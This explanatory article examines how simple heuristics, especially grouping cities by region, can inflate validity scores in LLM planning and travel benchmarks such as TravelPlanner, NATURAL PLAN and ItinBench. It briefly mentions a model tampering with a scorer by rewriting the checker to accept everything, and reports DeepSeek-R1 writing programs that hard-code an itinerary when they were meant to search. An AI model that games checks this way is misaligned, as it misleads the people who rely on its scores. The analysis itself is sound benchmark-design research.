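# Shortcut solutions in planning benchmarks: how simple heuristics such as grouping by region can inflate validity scores

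## Planning tasks, plan checkers and what counts as a shortcut

A planning benchmark is a set of tasks that tests whether an AI system can find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Typical tasks are stacking blocks in a given order, routing parcels between cities or drawing up a travel itinerary. The system is now usually a large language model, which reads the task as text and writes a plan. A program called a plan checker then tests whether the plan obeys the rules of the task and reaches the goal. The model's validity score is the share of its plans that pass.

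The intended reasoning in a planning benchmark is usually to look ahead, notice when a line of action leads nowhere, and back out of it. A high validity score suggests that the model reasoned in something like this way, but the tasks may share a regularity that lets a much simpler rule succeed. For example, visiting cities region by region can be enough to pass some route checks. Such a rule is a shortcut, and a benchmark that allows one can overstate what a model can do. The size of the overstatement depends on details of the tasks and the checker, so both need exact definitions.

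### A delivery task

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) uses the standard definition of a planning task from automated planning, the branch of computer science that studies programs for finding plans. A planning task has five parts, written (S, A, γ, s₀, G). S is the set of all possible states, and A is the set of actions. The transition function γ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state. The starting state is s₀, and G is the set of states that satisfy the goal.

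A small delivery task, using the truck rules from one of their test domains, shows what each part does. It has one parcel, one truck and two places in the same city, a depot and a shop. The truck can be at either place, and the parcel can be at either place or in the truck, which makes six states. Both start at the depot, and the goal is to have the parcel at the shop. The goal does not restrict where the truck ends up, so G contains two states, one for each truck location.

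The actions are loading, driving and unloading. Loading requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same place, and it moves the parcel into the truck. Driving requires the truck to be at the place it leaves from. Unloading requires the parcel to be in the truck, and it puts the parcel down where the truck is. The function γ is undefined when a requirement isn't met, so it has no value for loading at the shop while the parcel is still at the depot.

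A plan is a sequence of actions, and it can have four properties that are easy to confuse. It is executable if each action's requirements hold when its turn comes. It is goal-reaching if the goal holds at the end. It is valid if it is both executable and goal-reaching. It is optimal if it is valid and no other valid plan is shorter, or has a lower total cost when actions have different costs.

| Plan | Executable | Goal-reaching | Valid | Optimal |
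|---|---|---|---|---|
| load, drive to shop, unload | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| load, drive to shop, drive to depot, drive to shop, unload | yes | yes | yes | no |
| load, drive to shop | yes | no | no | no |
| drive to shop, unload | no | only if the broken rule goes unnoticed | no | no |

In the last plan, the truck arrives empty, so there is nothing to unload. A careless program that applied the effects of unloading anyway would list the parcel at the shop (and still at the depot, because no action removed it from there). A test that checked only whether the parcel was at the shop would pass this plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues raise the same objection to success rates based only on the final outcome, since a run can reach the goal after an illegal step.

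One study asked four older models, two from the GPT-4o family and two from the Gemini 2.0 family, for complete plans under six prompting strategies. The main reason for failure was that plans included actions whose requirements were not met. Depending on the strategy, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action that the model could not legally take at that point, while only 2.5% to 9% were executable but missed the goal. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) argues for reporting executability separately from validity, because one wrong step in thirty makes the whole plan invalid. Several of the training methods tested in that paper made plans executable more often without making them valid more often.

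A plan can also be valid without being optimal. The second plan in the table takes five actions where three would do. Plan quality means how close a valid plan comes to the best one, and a common measure divides the optimal length by the actual length, which here gives 3/5, or 0.6. In the experiments of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 83% of the successful plans were optimal. *ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for travel planning. When models were asked for itineraries in Philadelphia, about 60% passed the checks even when the prompt supplied all the necessary information, and the routes were 15% to 38% longer than necessary. The checks cover missing entries, places that do not appear in the supplied data, and the traveller's preferences. Distance is measured separately, so a plan with a wasteful route can still pass. The models tested, including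 GPT-4o and o1, are now some generations old, but the gap between the two measures comes from the design of the checks and does not depend on the model.

### What the checker receives

*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the best-known plan checker in classical planning, which was first built for an international planning competition, where it had to check several thousand plans. The checker, also called VAL, takes a plan and a task written in PDDL, the standard language for describing planning tasks. Starting from s₀, it tests whether the first action's requirements hold, applies the action's effects, and then does the same for each later action. If it reaches the end of the plan, it compares the final state with the goal. Given "drive to shop, unload", it stops at the second action and reports that the parcel is not in the truck.

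A plan checker takes only the task and the finished plan as input. Suppose three solvers all return "load, drive to shop, unload". The first explored the task's six states and found the shortest path through them. The second worked backwards, reasoning that the parcel must be in the truck before it can be unloaded at the shop, and that the truck must be where the parcel is before the parcel can be loaded. The third writes these same actions for every delivery task, regardless of the task description. The checker returns the same correct verdict for all three. That verdict is enough for a dispatcher who only wants the parcel delivered, but it becomes a problem when someone treats it as evidence about the solver.

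Validity scores don't measure the size of this blind spot, but a study in a neighbouring field estimated a similar one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied hard science questions, where benchmarks usually compare only the final answer with a reference. They built an automatic judge to read the full solutions. Depending on the model, the judge found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers came from an invalid method, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fits. The range is rough because the judge agreed with human experts on only about three in four solutions.

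The figures do not carry over directly to planning, because the meaning of "invalid method" changes with the task. In one of Ren and colleagues' cases, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers and found the primes, bypassing the number theory the question was meant to test. In planning, trying candidate sequences and discarding the failures is search, which is normally part of the intended reasoning. Ren and colleagues allow for this because they judge a technique by its role in the solution and do not count a method as a hack merely because it differs from the reference solution.

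### Two senses of "validity"

A plan is valid if it works, but "validity" has an older meaning in psychology and testing, where a test is valid if it measures what its creators say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls this construct validity, or more plainly measurement validity, and defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. The paper reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with 29 experts and found that 53.4% of the articles offered at least some evidence of construct validity.

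A benchmark can produce a very high validity score and still have almost no measurement validity. For example, a hundred delivery tasks might have different place names and parcel contents, but all start with the truck and the parcel in the same place. A solver that always writes "load, drive, unload" would score 100% because every plan is valid, but that score would not be evidence that the solver looks ahead.

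*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' formal definition of a planning task rules this out by requiring the initial state s₀ to lie outside the set of goal states G, so an empty plan can never succeed.

*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) reports a similar weakness in its own benchmark and includes it in the main results table. The benchmark has 1,000 everyday planning problems in Bangla, 256 of which have no solution and should be answered "infeasible". A program that gives this answer to every problem scores 25.6% without producing a plan, and seven of the eleven model configurations tested scored lower. Qwen3.5-27B, with its extended reasoning switched off, scored 30.9%, but only about 14.5 of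 those points came from correct plans, while about 16.4 came from correctly answering "infeasible". GPT-6.1 Sol, at the top of the table, gave the correct plan on 98.4% of the solvable problems, which no fixed response could do.

### When a rule counts as a shortcut

A rule is a shortcut if it passes many of the benchmark's task instances without the intended reasoning, but fails when a regularity those instances happen to share is removed and the rules of the task stay the same. A simple rule that still works after that change is not a shortcut.

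"Load, drive, unload" meets both conditions in the imaginary benchmark. It relies on the truck and parcel starting in the same place, a regularity that probably comes from the generator, the program that produces the task instances. If the generator sometimes started the truck at the shop instead, the available actions and the goal would stay the same, but a valid plan for those instances would take four actions: drive to depot, load, drive to shop, unload. The fixed rule would fail at its first step, because the parcel is not where the truck is. A solver that checks what loading requires would handle both versions. The "infeasible" program is also a shortcut by this test, since its score falls to zero if Masud and colleagues' unsolvable problems are left out.

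The second condition is harder to apply to a rule that yields a valid plan on every possible instance of a domain, because there may be no regularity to remove without changing the domain itself. Removing a regularity can also make the tasks harder in other ways (four actions here instead of three), so a lower score might be due entirely to the added difficulty.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, apply much the same test to single answers in mathematics and coding. In one set-up, they add to the question a sentence in which a Stanford professor endorses the correct answer. If the model is right with the sentence and wrong without it, they class its reasoning as a shortcut. They knew what to remove because they had planted the cue themselves, whereas the designer of a planning benchmark has to find the regularity first.

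The idea is much older than language models. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, traced the performance to the people asking the questions. They unknowingly bent forward slightly after posing a problem and raised their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started and stopped tapping in response to those movements. He answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst could also make Hans give a wrong answer. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14.

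*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups this and many other cases under the term "shortcut learning". It describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its simplest demonstration, a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than chance when the researchers varied the positions, because it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance. Geirhos and colleagues point out that testing on more pictures with the old layout could not have exposed this, since a rule based on shape and a rule based on position give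 the same answers there.

Memorisation and tampering with the scorer can also produce undeserved scores, but they differ from shortcuts. A model that has memorised the answers reproduces particular plans from its training data, and it fails on any new instance, even one with the regularity that would let a shortcut succeed. A model that tampers with the scorer, for instance by rewriting the checker to accept everything, gets credit for plans that do not work, whereas a shortcut produces valid plans without altering the checker.

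Finally, a benchmark can contain a shortcut that a given model does not use. A model that follows the fixed rule will score 100% on the hundred delivery tasks, but so will a model that searches carefully, so the score cannot be used to distinguish them. Determining whether a particular model took the shortcut requires evidence about its behaviour on other tasks.

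## How grouping cities by region can pass a route check

The fixed rule in the delivery example worked because every task had the same three-step answer. Route planning allows a less obvious shortcut that works even when tasks have different answers and seem to require a search. The example below is invented, with numbers simple enough to work out every score exactly.

### A nine-city trip

A traveller wants to visit nine cities once each, in any order, using only the direct flights on a list. Three of the cities are in Europe (Madrid, Paris and Rome), three in South America (Bogotá, Lima and Santiago) and three in East Asia (Seoul, Taipei and Tokyo). All flights run in both directions. The generator always lists the flights between cities in the same region, and it lists each flight between regions with 50% probability, independently of the others. A solver returns the nine cities in order,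 and the checker confirms that each city appears exactly once and that all eight legs are on the list.

Mathematicians call such a route a Hamiltonian path, or a Hamiltonian cycle if it returns to its starting point. *CaVE* (2026), a paper on logic programming, uses the cycle version on an airline map as an example. The map has 17 flights, so there are 2¹⁷ (131,072) ways to choose which ones to buy, and the program's constraints rule out those that don't make a valid trip. No known method is fast on every large map, which makes the problem look like a fair test of planning. The intended reasoning is to extend a route city by city and backtrack when the remaining cities become unreachable.

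A solver that ignores the list and names the cities in random order rarely succeeds. Legs within a region always exist, so only a crossing between regions can fail, and an order with k crossings is valid with probability (1/2)ᵏ. There are 362,880 possible orders, but k depends only on the sequence of regions. There are 1,680 such sequences, each covering 216 orders.

| Crossings (k) | Region patterns | Chance that every crossing exists | Patterns × chance |
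|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 25% | 1.50 |
| 3 | 36 | 12.5% | 4.50 |
| 4 | 150 | 6.25% | 9.38 |
| 5 | 360 | 3.13% | 11.25 |
| 6 | 510 | 1.56% | 7.97 |
| 7 | 444 | 0.78% | 3.47 |
| 8 | 174 | 0.39% | 0.68 |

The last column adds up to about 38.74. Dividing by 1,680 gives the average chance of success, about 2.3%.

Region grouping means visiting all the cities in one region before starting on the next. With three regions, this takes two crossings, the fewest possible, so a grouped order is valid 25% of the time, almost eleven times as often as a random order. The solver needs only the region of each city to do this, not the flight list.

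A rule that reads a little of the flight list scores much higher. Suppose it always goes from Europe to South America to East Asia and takes the first listed flight at each border. If the first of these flights is Rome to Lima, the rule visits Madrid and Paris before Rome. Because it enters South America at Lima, it has to leave from Bogotá or Santiago. All nine possible flights at the first border are missing in only one task in 512, and all six at the second are missing in one task in 64. The rule therefore succeeds with probability 511/512 × 63/64, or 98.2%.

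Most of the rule's failures come from arriving in the wrong South American city. A slightly more complex rule is to compare the flights at both borders before choosing one at either. This succeeds 99.6% of the time, failing only if one border has no flights or if the only South American city with flights from Europe is also the only one with flights to East Asia. Comparing the borders involves a little looking ahead, but neither rule requires undoing a choice or reading the list anywhere except at the borders.

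### The same trip without regions

Region grouping counts as a shortcut only if it also fails when the regional structure disappears. The nine cities form 36 pairs, 9 within a region and 27 between regions. The generator lists flights for all 9 pairs within regions and, on average, 13.5 of the other 27, for a total of 22.5. A control version can keep the same expected number of flights by giving every pair the same probability, 22.5/36 = 0.625. The city names stay the same, but their regions no longer help predict the flights.

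Every order now has eight uncertain legs, so a grouped order, like any other, is valid with probability 0.625⁸, or about 2.3%. The rules that use the list to choose border crossings still find them almost every time, but they don't check the six legs within regions. The probability that all six exist is 0.625⁶, or about 6%.

| Rule | Dense regions | No regional structure |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 2.3% | 2.3% |
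| Grouped order, list unread | 25% | 2.3% |
| Grouped order, first listed flight at each border | 98.2% | 5.9% |
| Grouped order, both crossings chosen together | 99.6% | 6.0% |

There is little evidence that the control task is simply harder. The average number of valid orders per task is 8,368 with regions and 8,449 without them, so random guessing works about equally well on both. A thorough search would solve nearly all the control tasks. The most common obstacle would be a city with no flights, which occurs in about 0.35% of them. Similar averages do not guarantee equal difficulty for every search method, but a shortage of valid orders is unlikely to explain the fall from 98% to 6%.

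### Why real maps have this structure

Real airlines link cities more densely within regions than between them. In *The world-wide air transportation network*, Guimerà, Mossa and colleagues mapped the non-stop passenger flights between 3,883 cities during one week in November 2000. When two cities both had a flight to a third, they also had a flight to each other 62% of the time, compared with 4.9% in a randomised version of the network. The researchers then used an algorithm to sort the cities into communities based only on their flights. About 95% of the cities had most of their links inside their own community.

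Later studies found similar patterns. Verma, Araújo and Herrmann (2014), in *Revealing the structure of the world airline network*, found 20 communities among 3,237 airports. Fischetti, Mancini and colleagues (2026), in *Block-Fitness Modeling of the Global Air Mobility Network*, divided the world into 11 regions and found that travel clustered strongly within them. The 2026 study's data record passengers' origins and final destinations, regardless of layovers, so they are weaker evidence about which direct flights a task would list.

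Real regions are messier than the constructed ones, which would lower a region-grouping solver's score. The communities do not always follow continents. In the data of Guimerà and colleagues, India belongs mostly with the Arabian Peninsula and north-eastern Africa, while China and Japan belong with Southeast Asia. A solver that groups Delhi with Tokyo and Seoul would therefore expect too many flights between them. Many small airports also have flights only to a single hub, a pattern that Verma and colleagues describe as star-like. A traveller who may visit each city only once cannot keep returning to the hub, so region grouping fails there, and often no valid route exists.

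The choice of cities can hide many of the flaws in a route grouped only by region. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for group trips in China, samples the largest cities at three times the rate of ordinary tourist cities. It also draws its multi-city trips from 175 geographically coherent clusters to make the routes realistic. This is a reasonable aim for a travel benchmark, but it means that the generator does some of the grouping before a model receives the task.

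### What models know about maps

Region grouping also requires a solver to identify which cities belong together, and many language models can do this. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models on sorting small sets of cities by country or continent. GPT-5.1 scored 98.1%, and Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, scored 96.5%. The average was only 74.5% because several models did much worse, with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest at 21.5%. A lack of geographic knowledge probably doesn't explain Gemini's score, since it named the right country for 96.8% of the coordinates in another GPSBench test.

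The models did worse on finer judgements, averaging 59.3% when Truong and colleagues asked which of four cities was closest to a fifth. The researchers also re-ran a set of 22 questions about compass directions, in which models tended to place Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States. Portland is actually slightly farther north. Supplying the coordinates raised the score on questions of this kind from 70% to 100%. The set is tiny, but it shows models using a city's region as a stand-in for its location.

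A model can know where cities are without knowing which flights connect them. *Iti-Validator* (2025) tested itineraries written by language models and found that they included flights that do not exist, such as a direct flight from Surat in India to Doha. The trip-planning problems in *LongProc* (2025) are closer to the nine-city task. They list the available direct flights, yet GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced a plan with an unlisted flight from Barcelona to Santorini. A solver that assumes nearby cities have flights between them would make this kind of error, but so would one that misread or lost track of a long list.

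### When grouping is a sound method

In many routing problems, grouping nearby places is good practice. *Learning for routing* (2025), a review of machine learning for route planning, describes a delivery system that learns from drivers the order in which to visit zones and then optimises the route inside each zone. It also suggests that a language model might order five cities sensibly on a road trip because it has learned the real distances between them. *Wide-Horizon Thinking and Simulation-Based Evaluation for Real-World LLM Planning with Multifaceted Constraints* (2025) presents a travel planner that is designed to group nearby attractions into clusters and look for the shortest route within each one, trying every order if there are fewer than six places.

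Models do not always group well without such help. In one itinerary from Google Research's *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning*, a model sent the traveller on a long, unnecessary journey across a city. An optimisation step rearranged the activities into what the article calls a "more natural grouping".

In these systems the aim is a short or convenient route, and grouping directly helps achieve it. In the nine-city task the legs only have to exist, and grouping helps because the generator happened to list more flights within regions. Whether grouping deserves credit therefore depends on the claim the score is meant to support. A designer who wants to know if a model has practical travel sense might reward it. But the score would be misleading evidence that the model can search a network of flights and recover from dead ends.

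### Constraints that break the rule

Fixed dates are one of the simplest ways to defeat region grouping. If the traveller has to be in Paris at the first stop and in Rome at the last, every grouped order fails, because there is only one other European city to fill the seven stops in between. Less extreme dates can also rule out grouping. A grouped order fills stops 1 to 3 with one region, 4 to 6 with another and 7 to 9 with the last, so it fails whenever the dates put Paris and Rome in different blocks. If a designer takes those dates from a random order of the nine cities, this happens three quarters of the time.

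Dates make region grouping fail most often when they leave only one correct answer, as in the trip-planning tasks in *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024). A nine-city task has 8,368 valid orders on average, and only 324 of them are grouped by region. Suppose a designer picked one valid order at random and added dates until no other order worked. Region grouping could then succeed on only about 4% of tasks, even with a perfect choice of crossings.

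Missing flights inside a region are almost as damaging. If the generator removes one of the three flights within each region, an order chosen blindly avoids the gap in one region one time in three and all three gaps one time in 27. This cuts the blind grouped score from 25% to 0.9%. The score for taking the first listed flight at each border falls from 98.2% to 3.6%. Someone could repair these rules by adding a check of the flights listed inside each region, and then a way to change a border crossing that leads to a dead end. With enough such repairs, the rule becomes a search and no longer counts as a shortcut.

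When flights between regions are rarer, careless grouping fails more often, but grouping becomes a better guide to the valid orders. If each of these flights exists with probability 1/10 instead of 1/2, a blind grouped order succeeds only 1% of the time, and taking the first listed flight at each border succeeds 29% of the time. However, valid routes with many crossings become even rarer, so grouped orders make up about half of the valid ones instead of 4%.

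Some benchmarks add other obstacles to shortcuts. *TREK* (2026) includes requests that a model should refuse because a required leg has no direct flight, so a rule that always returns a route will get those wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) keeps the names of real American cities but connects them with implausible links, including a ferry between Oklahoma City and Austin, so knowledge of real transport helps little.

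### Whether models group by region

No published study appears to have measured how often language models group cities by region in a task like this, or how much this adds to their validity scores. The calculations above give only the scores of the rules themselves.

In the closest experiment, Stillman and Kruspe (2025), in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, asked four open models (Llama 2 7B, two versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3-mini) to plan trips around the world. Each model planned a trip of at most 12 stops from each of 177 countries, by any means of transport. Stillman and Kruspe repeated the test with wording that explicitly asked for a circumnavigation. Routes from the larger Llama 3 model and Phi-3-mini averaged about 40,000 km or more, roughly the circumference of the Earth. Routes from the other two averaged around 30,000 km or less. Llama 2 and Phi-3-mini also kept more of their stops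 on the starting continent when the trip began in Africa.

Stillman and Kruspe report these distances and percentages and describe the shapes of some routes, but they do not report how often a model finished one region before starting the next. Their task had no list of permitted flights and no validity score. The share of stops on the starting continent does not show the order of the stops, because a route with six African stops out of twelve gives the same percentage whether those stops are consecutive or alternate with stops elsewhere. Even a count of region-by-region routes would be hard to interpret for this task, since a sensible trip around the world passes through one region after another anyway.

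## What the checkers in travel-planning benchmarks reward

In the nine-city trip, the checker tested only whether every flight was on the list. Published travel benchmarks test more, but plans made with very simple rules can still pass some of their checks. There is less evidence about whether models follow such rules, and several results have other explanations, including unusual scoring conventions and prompts that give away part of the task.

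### TravelPlanner's two layers

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days to one, two or three cities. The solver chooses transport, meals, attractions and rooms from a fixed database. Eight "commonsense" tests cover things the request doesn't mention, such as whether the plan repeats a restaurant. Up to five "hard" tests cover what the traveller asked for, including the budget. A plan counts as valid only if it passes every test that applies.

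*Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) details how the checking program applies these tests. Most of them concern one choice at a time, so a planner can pass them by following a simple rule, without looking ahead.

| What the checker tests | A rule that would pass |
|---|---|
| No restaurant or attraction appears twice | Cross each one off after using it |
| The stay in a room meets its minimum number of nights | Discard rooms that require a longer stay |
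| The room's type and house rules suit the request | Discard rooms that don't |
| Each requested cuisine appears at least once | Reserve one meal for each cuisine |
| The total cost is within budget | Take the cheapest option that remains |

Although every purchase affects how much of the budget is left for the others, the total is a simple sum, so choosing the cheapest option for each part gives the cheapest total. Xie and colleagues reset each budget using the cost of a human-written plan for the same request. This rules out extravagant plans, but not the cheapest plan that meets the other requirements, because that plan costs no more than the human one.

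The rule requires a list of cities to visit. Xie and colleagues supply this list in one version of the benchmark, which leaves at most six possible orders to compare. The test for a "reasonable city route" checks that the trip starts and ends at home, that the destinations are in the right state on longer trips, and that each destination has at least two consecutive entries in the plan. It doesn't measure distance, so a route that crosses the state unnecessarily can pass.

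Xie and colleagues ran a cruder rule baseline that minimised cost. It passed all the hard tests on 31.8% of the 1,000 test tasks, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo when given all the necessary information. But none of its plans passed all eight commonsense tests, so its validity score was 0%. A rule based only on cost will probably choose the cheapest restaurant repeatedly, for example. Its failure is weak evidence about how well a rule that discards unsuitable options first would do.

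GPT-4-Turbo doesn't seem to have followed that better rule. Its validity score was 0.6% when it had to gather the information itself and 4.4% when the information was supplied. With the information supplied, it passed the city-route test about 99% of the time but the minimum-stay test only 29% to 37% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the request. Xie and colleagues attribute failures on minimum stays and budgets to a lack of global planning. But the minimum-stay test only requires comparing two numbers, so the model may fail it simply because the request doesn't tell it to compare them.

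### Giving the model the checker's rules

Later work partly supports this explanation. Wang, Shi and colleagues developed a method in which a model attempts the same task many times, extracts useful findings and mistakes from each attempt, and receives them as advice in the next round. The method raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's validity score on TravelPlanner from 0.76% to 34.44%. Having the model repeatedly revise its own plan instead produced a score of 28.12%.

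Besides the advice, the prompt for the new method adds a list of "critical rules" that closely follow the checker's code. Some are rules a traveller might want anyway, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. Others are conventions of the program, such as that a taxi holds four people and a private car five, and that the day of return must include three meals and an attraction.

The basic prompt contains no such list, and its sample plan breaks one of the checker's rules by using the Olive Tree Cafe twice. The sample plan in the new method's prompt replaces the second visit with a different restaurant. A competing method, which pasted complete earlier plans into the prompt, scored 0%. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the long plans overwhelmed the model, but that prompt also required every meal to match the requested cuisine, which is stricter than the checker's rule.

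These differences make it hard to say how much of the increase came from recycled experience. A run that only added the rules to the basic prompt would help, but the reported comparison doesn't include one. It is also unclear how much feedback the model received from the checker. The paper describes the method as needing no external evaluator, yet its TravelPlanner prompt includes an instruction to analyse "evaluation results" for each plan, and the printed template has no slot for those results.

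The score of 34.44% shows that the model can often satisfy a written list of rules after several attempts at the same request. The rules don't supply the plan, since the model still has to find suitable rooms and restaurants and add up the costs. But the commonsense layer was meant to test whether a model follows such rules without being told them, and the new score doesn't measure that. The old score of 0.76% is also a poor measure of planning ability, because a model could plan well and still fail if it didn't know the conventions.

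A model can also learn the rules through training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) applies reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, to TravelPlanner. It counts a plan as a success only if the plan passes both layers of the official tests. Xie and colleagues encourage this kind of training on the benchmark's training set. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) changes the task by generating a list of valid actions from the database at each step. A model that chooses from the list can't invent a restaurant, which is one of the errors the original benchmark was meant to catch. Scores from these versions are not directly comparable with the 2024 results.

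### One labelled answer per trip

The trip task in NATURAL PLAN is harder to pass with rules that make one choice at a time. Zheng and colleagues generated 1,600 trips of three to ten European cities, each with a list of direct flights, the number of days to spend in each city and fixed dates for some cities. They added constraints meant to leave only one solution. The scoring program extracts the day, origin and destination of every flight and accepts the plan only if they all match the labelled answer.

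Some of the smaller trips are nevertheless very easy. In one example, the traveller wants to visit Helsinki, Barcelona and Florence. The only flights are between Helsinki and Barcelona and between Barcelona and Florence, so Barcelona has to come second. The traveller must meet a friend in Florence at the end of the trip, which settles the order. All three of the three-city trips printed in the paper are chains of flights with a fixed date for the city at one end. A solver can start with that city and follow the flights without choosing between routes. This rule would fail if the flight list branched, but the paper does not report how many trips are chains.

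Models in 2024 did not follow even this rule reliably. On the Florence trip, GPT-4o used a flight from Helsinki to Florence that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o scored 3.7% overall, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the five models, scored 34.8%. All five scored below 5% on trips with ten cities.

More recent results are uneven. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.4% for Gemini-3-flash on the trip task and 5.3% for GPT-5.4. Both scores are averages over three runs of 50 problems, with GPT-5-mini comparing each plan with the labelled answer. Random variation in the grading is unlikely to explain the gap, because the score varied by only two percentage points when GPT-5-mini graded the same GPT-5.4 trip plans three times.

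The way the benchmark counts days may largely explain why the score is only 5.3%. The Florence trip lasts 14 days, but the requested stays of 5, 5 and 6 days add up to 16. They fit only if each of the two flight days counts as a day in both cities. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 instead count a flight day only in the departure city. GPT-5.4 may well do the same, in which case it could choose the right order of cities and still fail. A very careful solver could infer the convention from the total, but the low score is still weak evidence that a model can't work out a route.

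A rule that ignores the dates or the flight list is unlikely to explain Gemini's 98.4%, because the checker accepts only one itinerary for each task. The score could still reflect memorisation, since the tasks have been in use since 2024.

La Malfa and colleagues also found calendar tasks in NATURAL PLAN with several valid answers but only one labelled as correct. In one example from the original paper, Harold is free all day, Patrick has five busy periods, and the solver has to find half an hour for them to meet. The labelled answer is 9:30, but 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 and 16:30 also work, and the task doesn't require the earliest time. Exact matching would reject all five. This kind of fault lowers scores, so a benchmark can understate a model's ability on some tasks and overstate it on others.

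Checking the constraints directly solves the problem of multiple answers. *LongProc* does this for its version of the trip task and gives the model a step-by-step search procedure that includes backtracking. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 95% of the trips whose written search averaged about 1,200 tokens (word fragments), but only 5% of those whose search averaged 5,300. The procedure was the same in both groups, so a high score on trips with short searches is weak evidence that a model can sustain a long one.

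### Programs that already contain the answer

Some researchers ask models to write a program that finds the plan, instead of writing the plan directly. The program should state the constraints and then search for a solution, which would make the reasoning easier to inspect. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on the three NATURAL PLAN tasks and a set of logic puzzles. For each NATURAL PLAN task, the paper wrote out the constraints for 100 examples and accepted any plan that satisfied them.

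Some programs did no searching. In one trip-planning example, DeepSeek-R1 worked out an itinerary in its reasoning and then wrote a program that printed it. The checker can't distinguish this program from one that searches. Amonkar and colleagues read 160 reasoning samples from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 and found that fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's were mainly about writing code. In most of the others, the model tried to solve the problem itself before producing a working program, and in some it hard-coded the answer.

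A hard-coded answer isn't quite a shortcut in the earlier sense, because it doesn't supply a rule that works on other tasks. The program is no evidence that the model searched properly before writing it, though the model may have. It would print the same itinerary even if someone changed the dates.

### Routes with the clusters supplied

Wang and colleagues score the route separately from validity in ItinBench, which shows what the validity score leaves out. Their rule baseline filters the places by the traveller's preferences and then repeatedly chooses the nearest one. All of its plans passed the validity checks, while the best model reached 66.7%. The request calls for filtering, so this rule is not obviously a shortcut, but its perfect score shows that a planner can pass the checks without looking ahead.

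The researchers score a route by comparing its length with that of an optimised route through the same places. They first gave the models all the data without asking for a short route, then repeated the test with that request. In a third version, they supplied a filtered list of places and text that grouped nearby places into clusters. In a fourth, the model obtained this information by calling tools. The table gives the extra distance over the whole trip for the first three versions.

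| Model | All data, no route request | All data, short route requested | Filtered data and clusters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 24.9% | 23.2% |
| Mistral Large | 27.9% | 26.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 28.5% | 15.2% |
| o1 | 24.0% | 9.1% | 7.5% |

The researchers conclude that the models mostly depend on written spatial cues and do little spatial reasoning. The results for GPT-4o and Mistral Large are consistent with this. The clusters partly group the places by region, so a model can shorten its route by keeping the listed groups together, without calculating any distances. However, the third version also shortened the list of places, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Most of o1's improvement came before it received any clusters, when the prompt simply asked for a short route.

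ItinBench also counts unnecessary jumps between clusters, which can give a different result from measuring distance. The rule baseline made 86% more cluster visits than the optimised grouping, but its routes were only 9.2% too long. When o1 was given the clusters, its excess cluster visits fell to 6.9%, but its distance result was only slightly better than the baseline's. A good cluster score therefore shows that a model kept to the groups, which is only loosely related to finding a short route.

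### Loose and tight constraints

The heuristics for TravelPlanner work because most choices can be made separately. Its constraints are loosely coupled, meaning that a choice that satisfies one rarely prevents the solver from satisfying another. Constraints are tightly coupled when such conflicts happen often.

Suppose a traveller wants to visit a museum and have lunch next door. The museum admits visitors at 11:00 or 14:00, and a visit takes two hours. If the only requirement for lunch is that it costs less than €20, the constraints are loosely coupled. The solver can choose the first museum slot and any meal under €20, and the plan will work. If the restaurant has only one free table, from 12:30 to 13:30, the constraints are tightly coupled. Choosing the first museum slot now makes lunch impossible, because the visit ends at 13:00. The solver has to consider the table before choosing the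 slot, or go back and change the slot.

A rule that makes each choice separately fails when the option that looks best on its own makes a later choice impossible. A shared budget also links the choices, but in TravelPlanner, taking the cheapest option for one purchase rarely makes another impossible.

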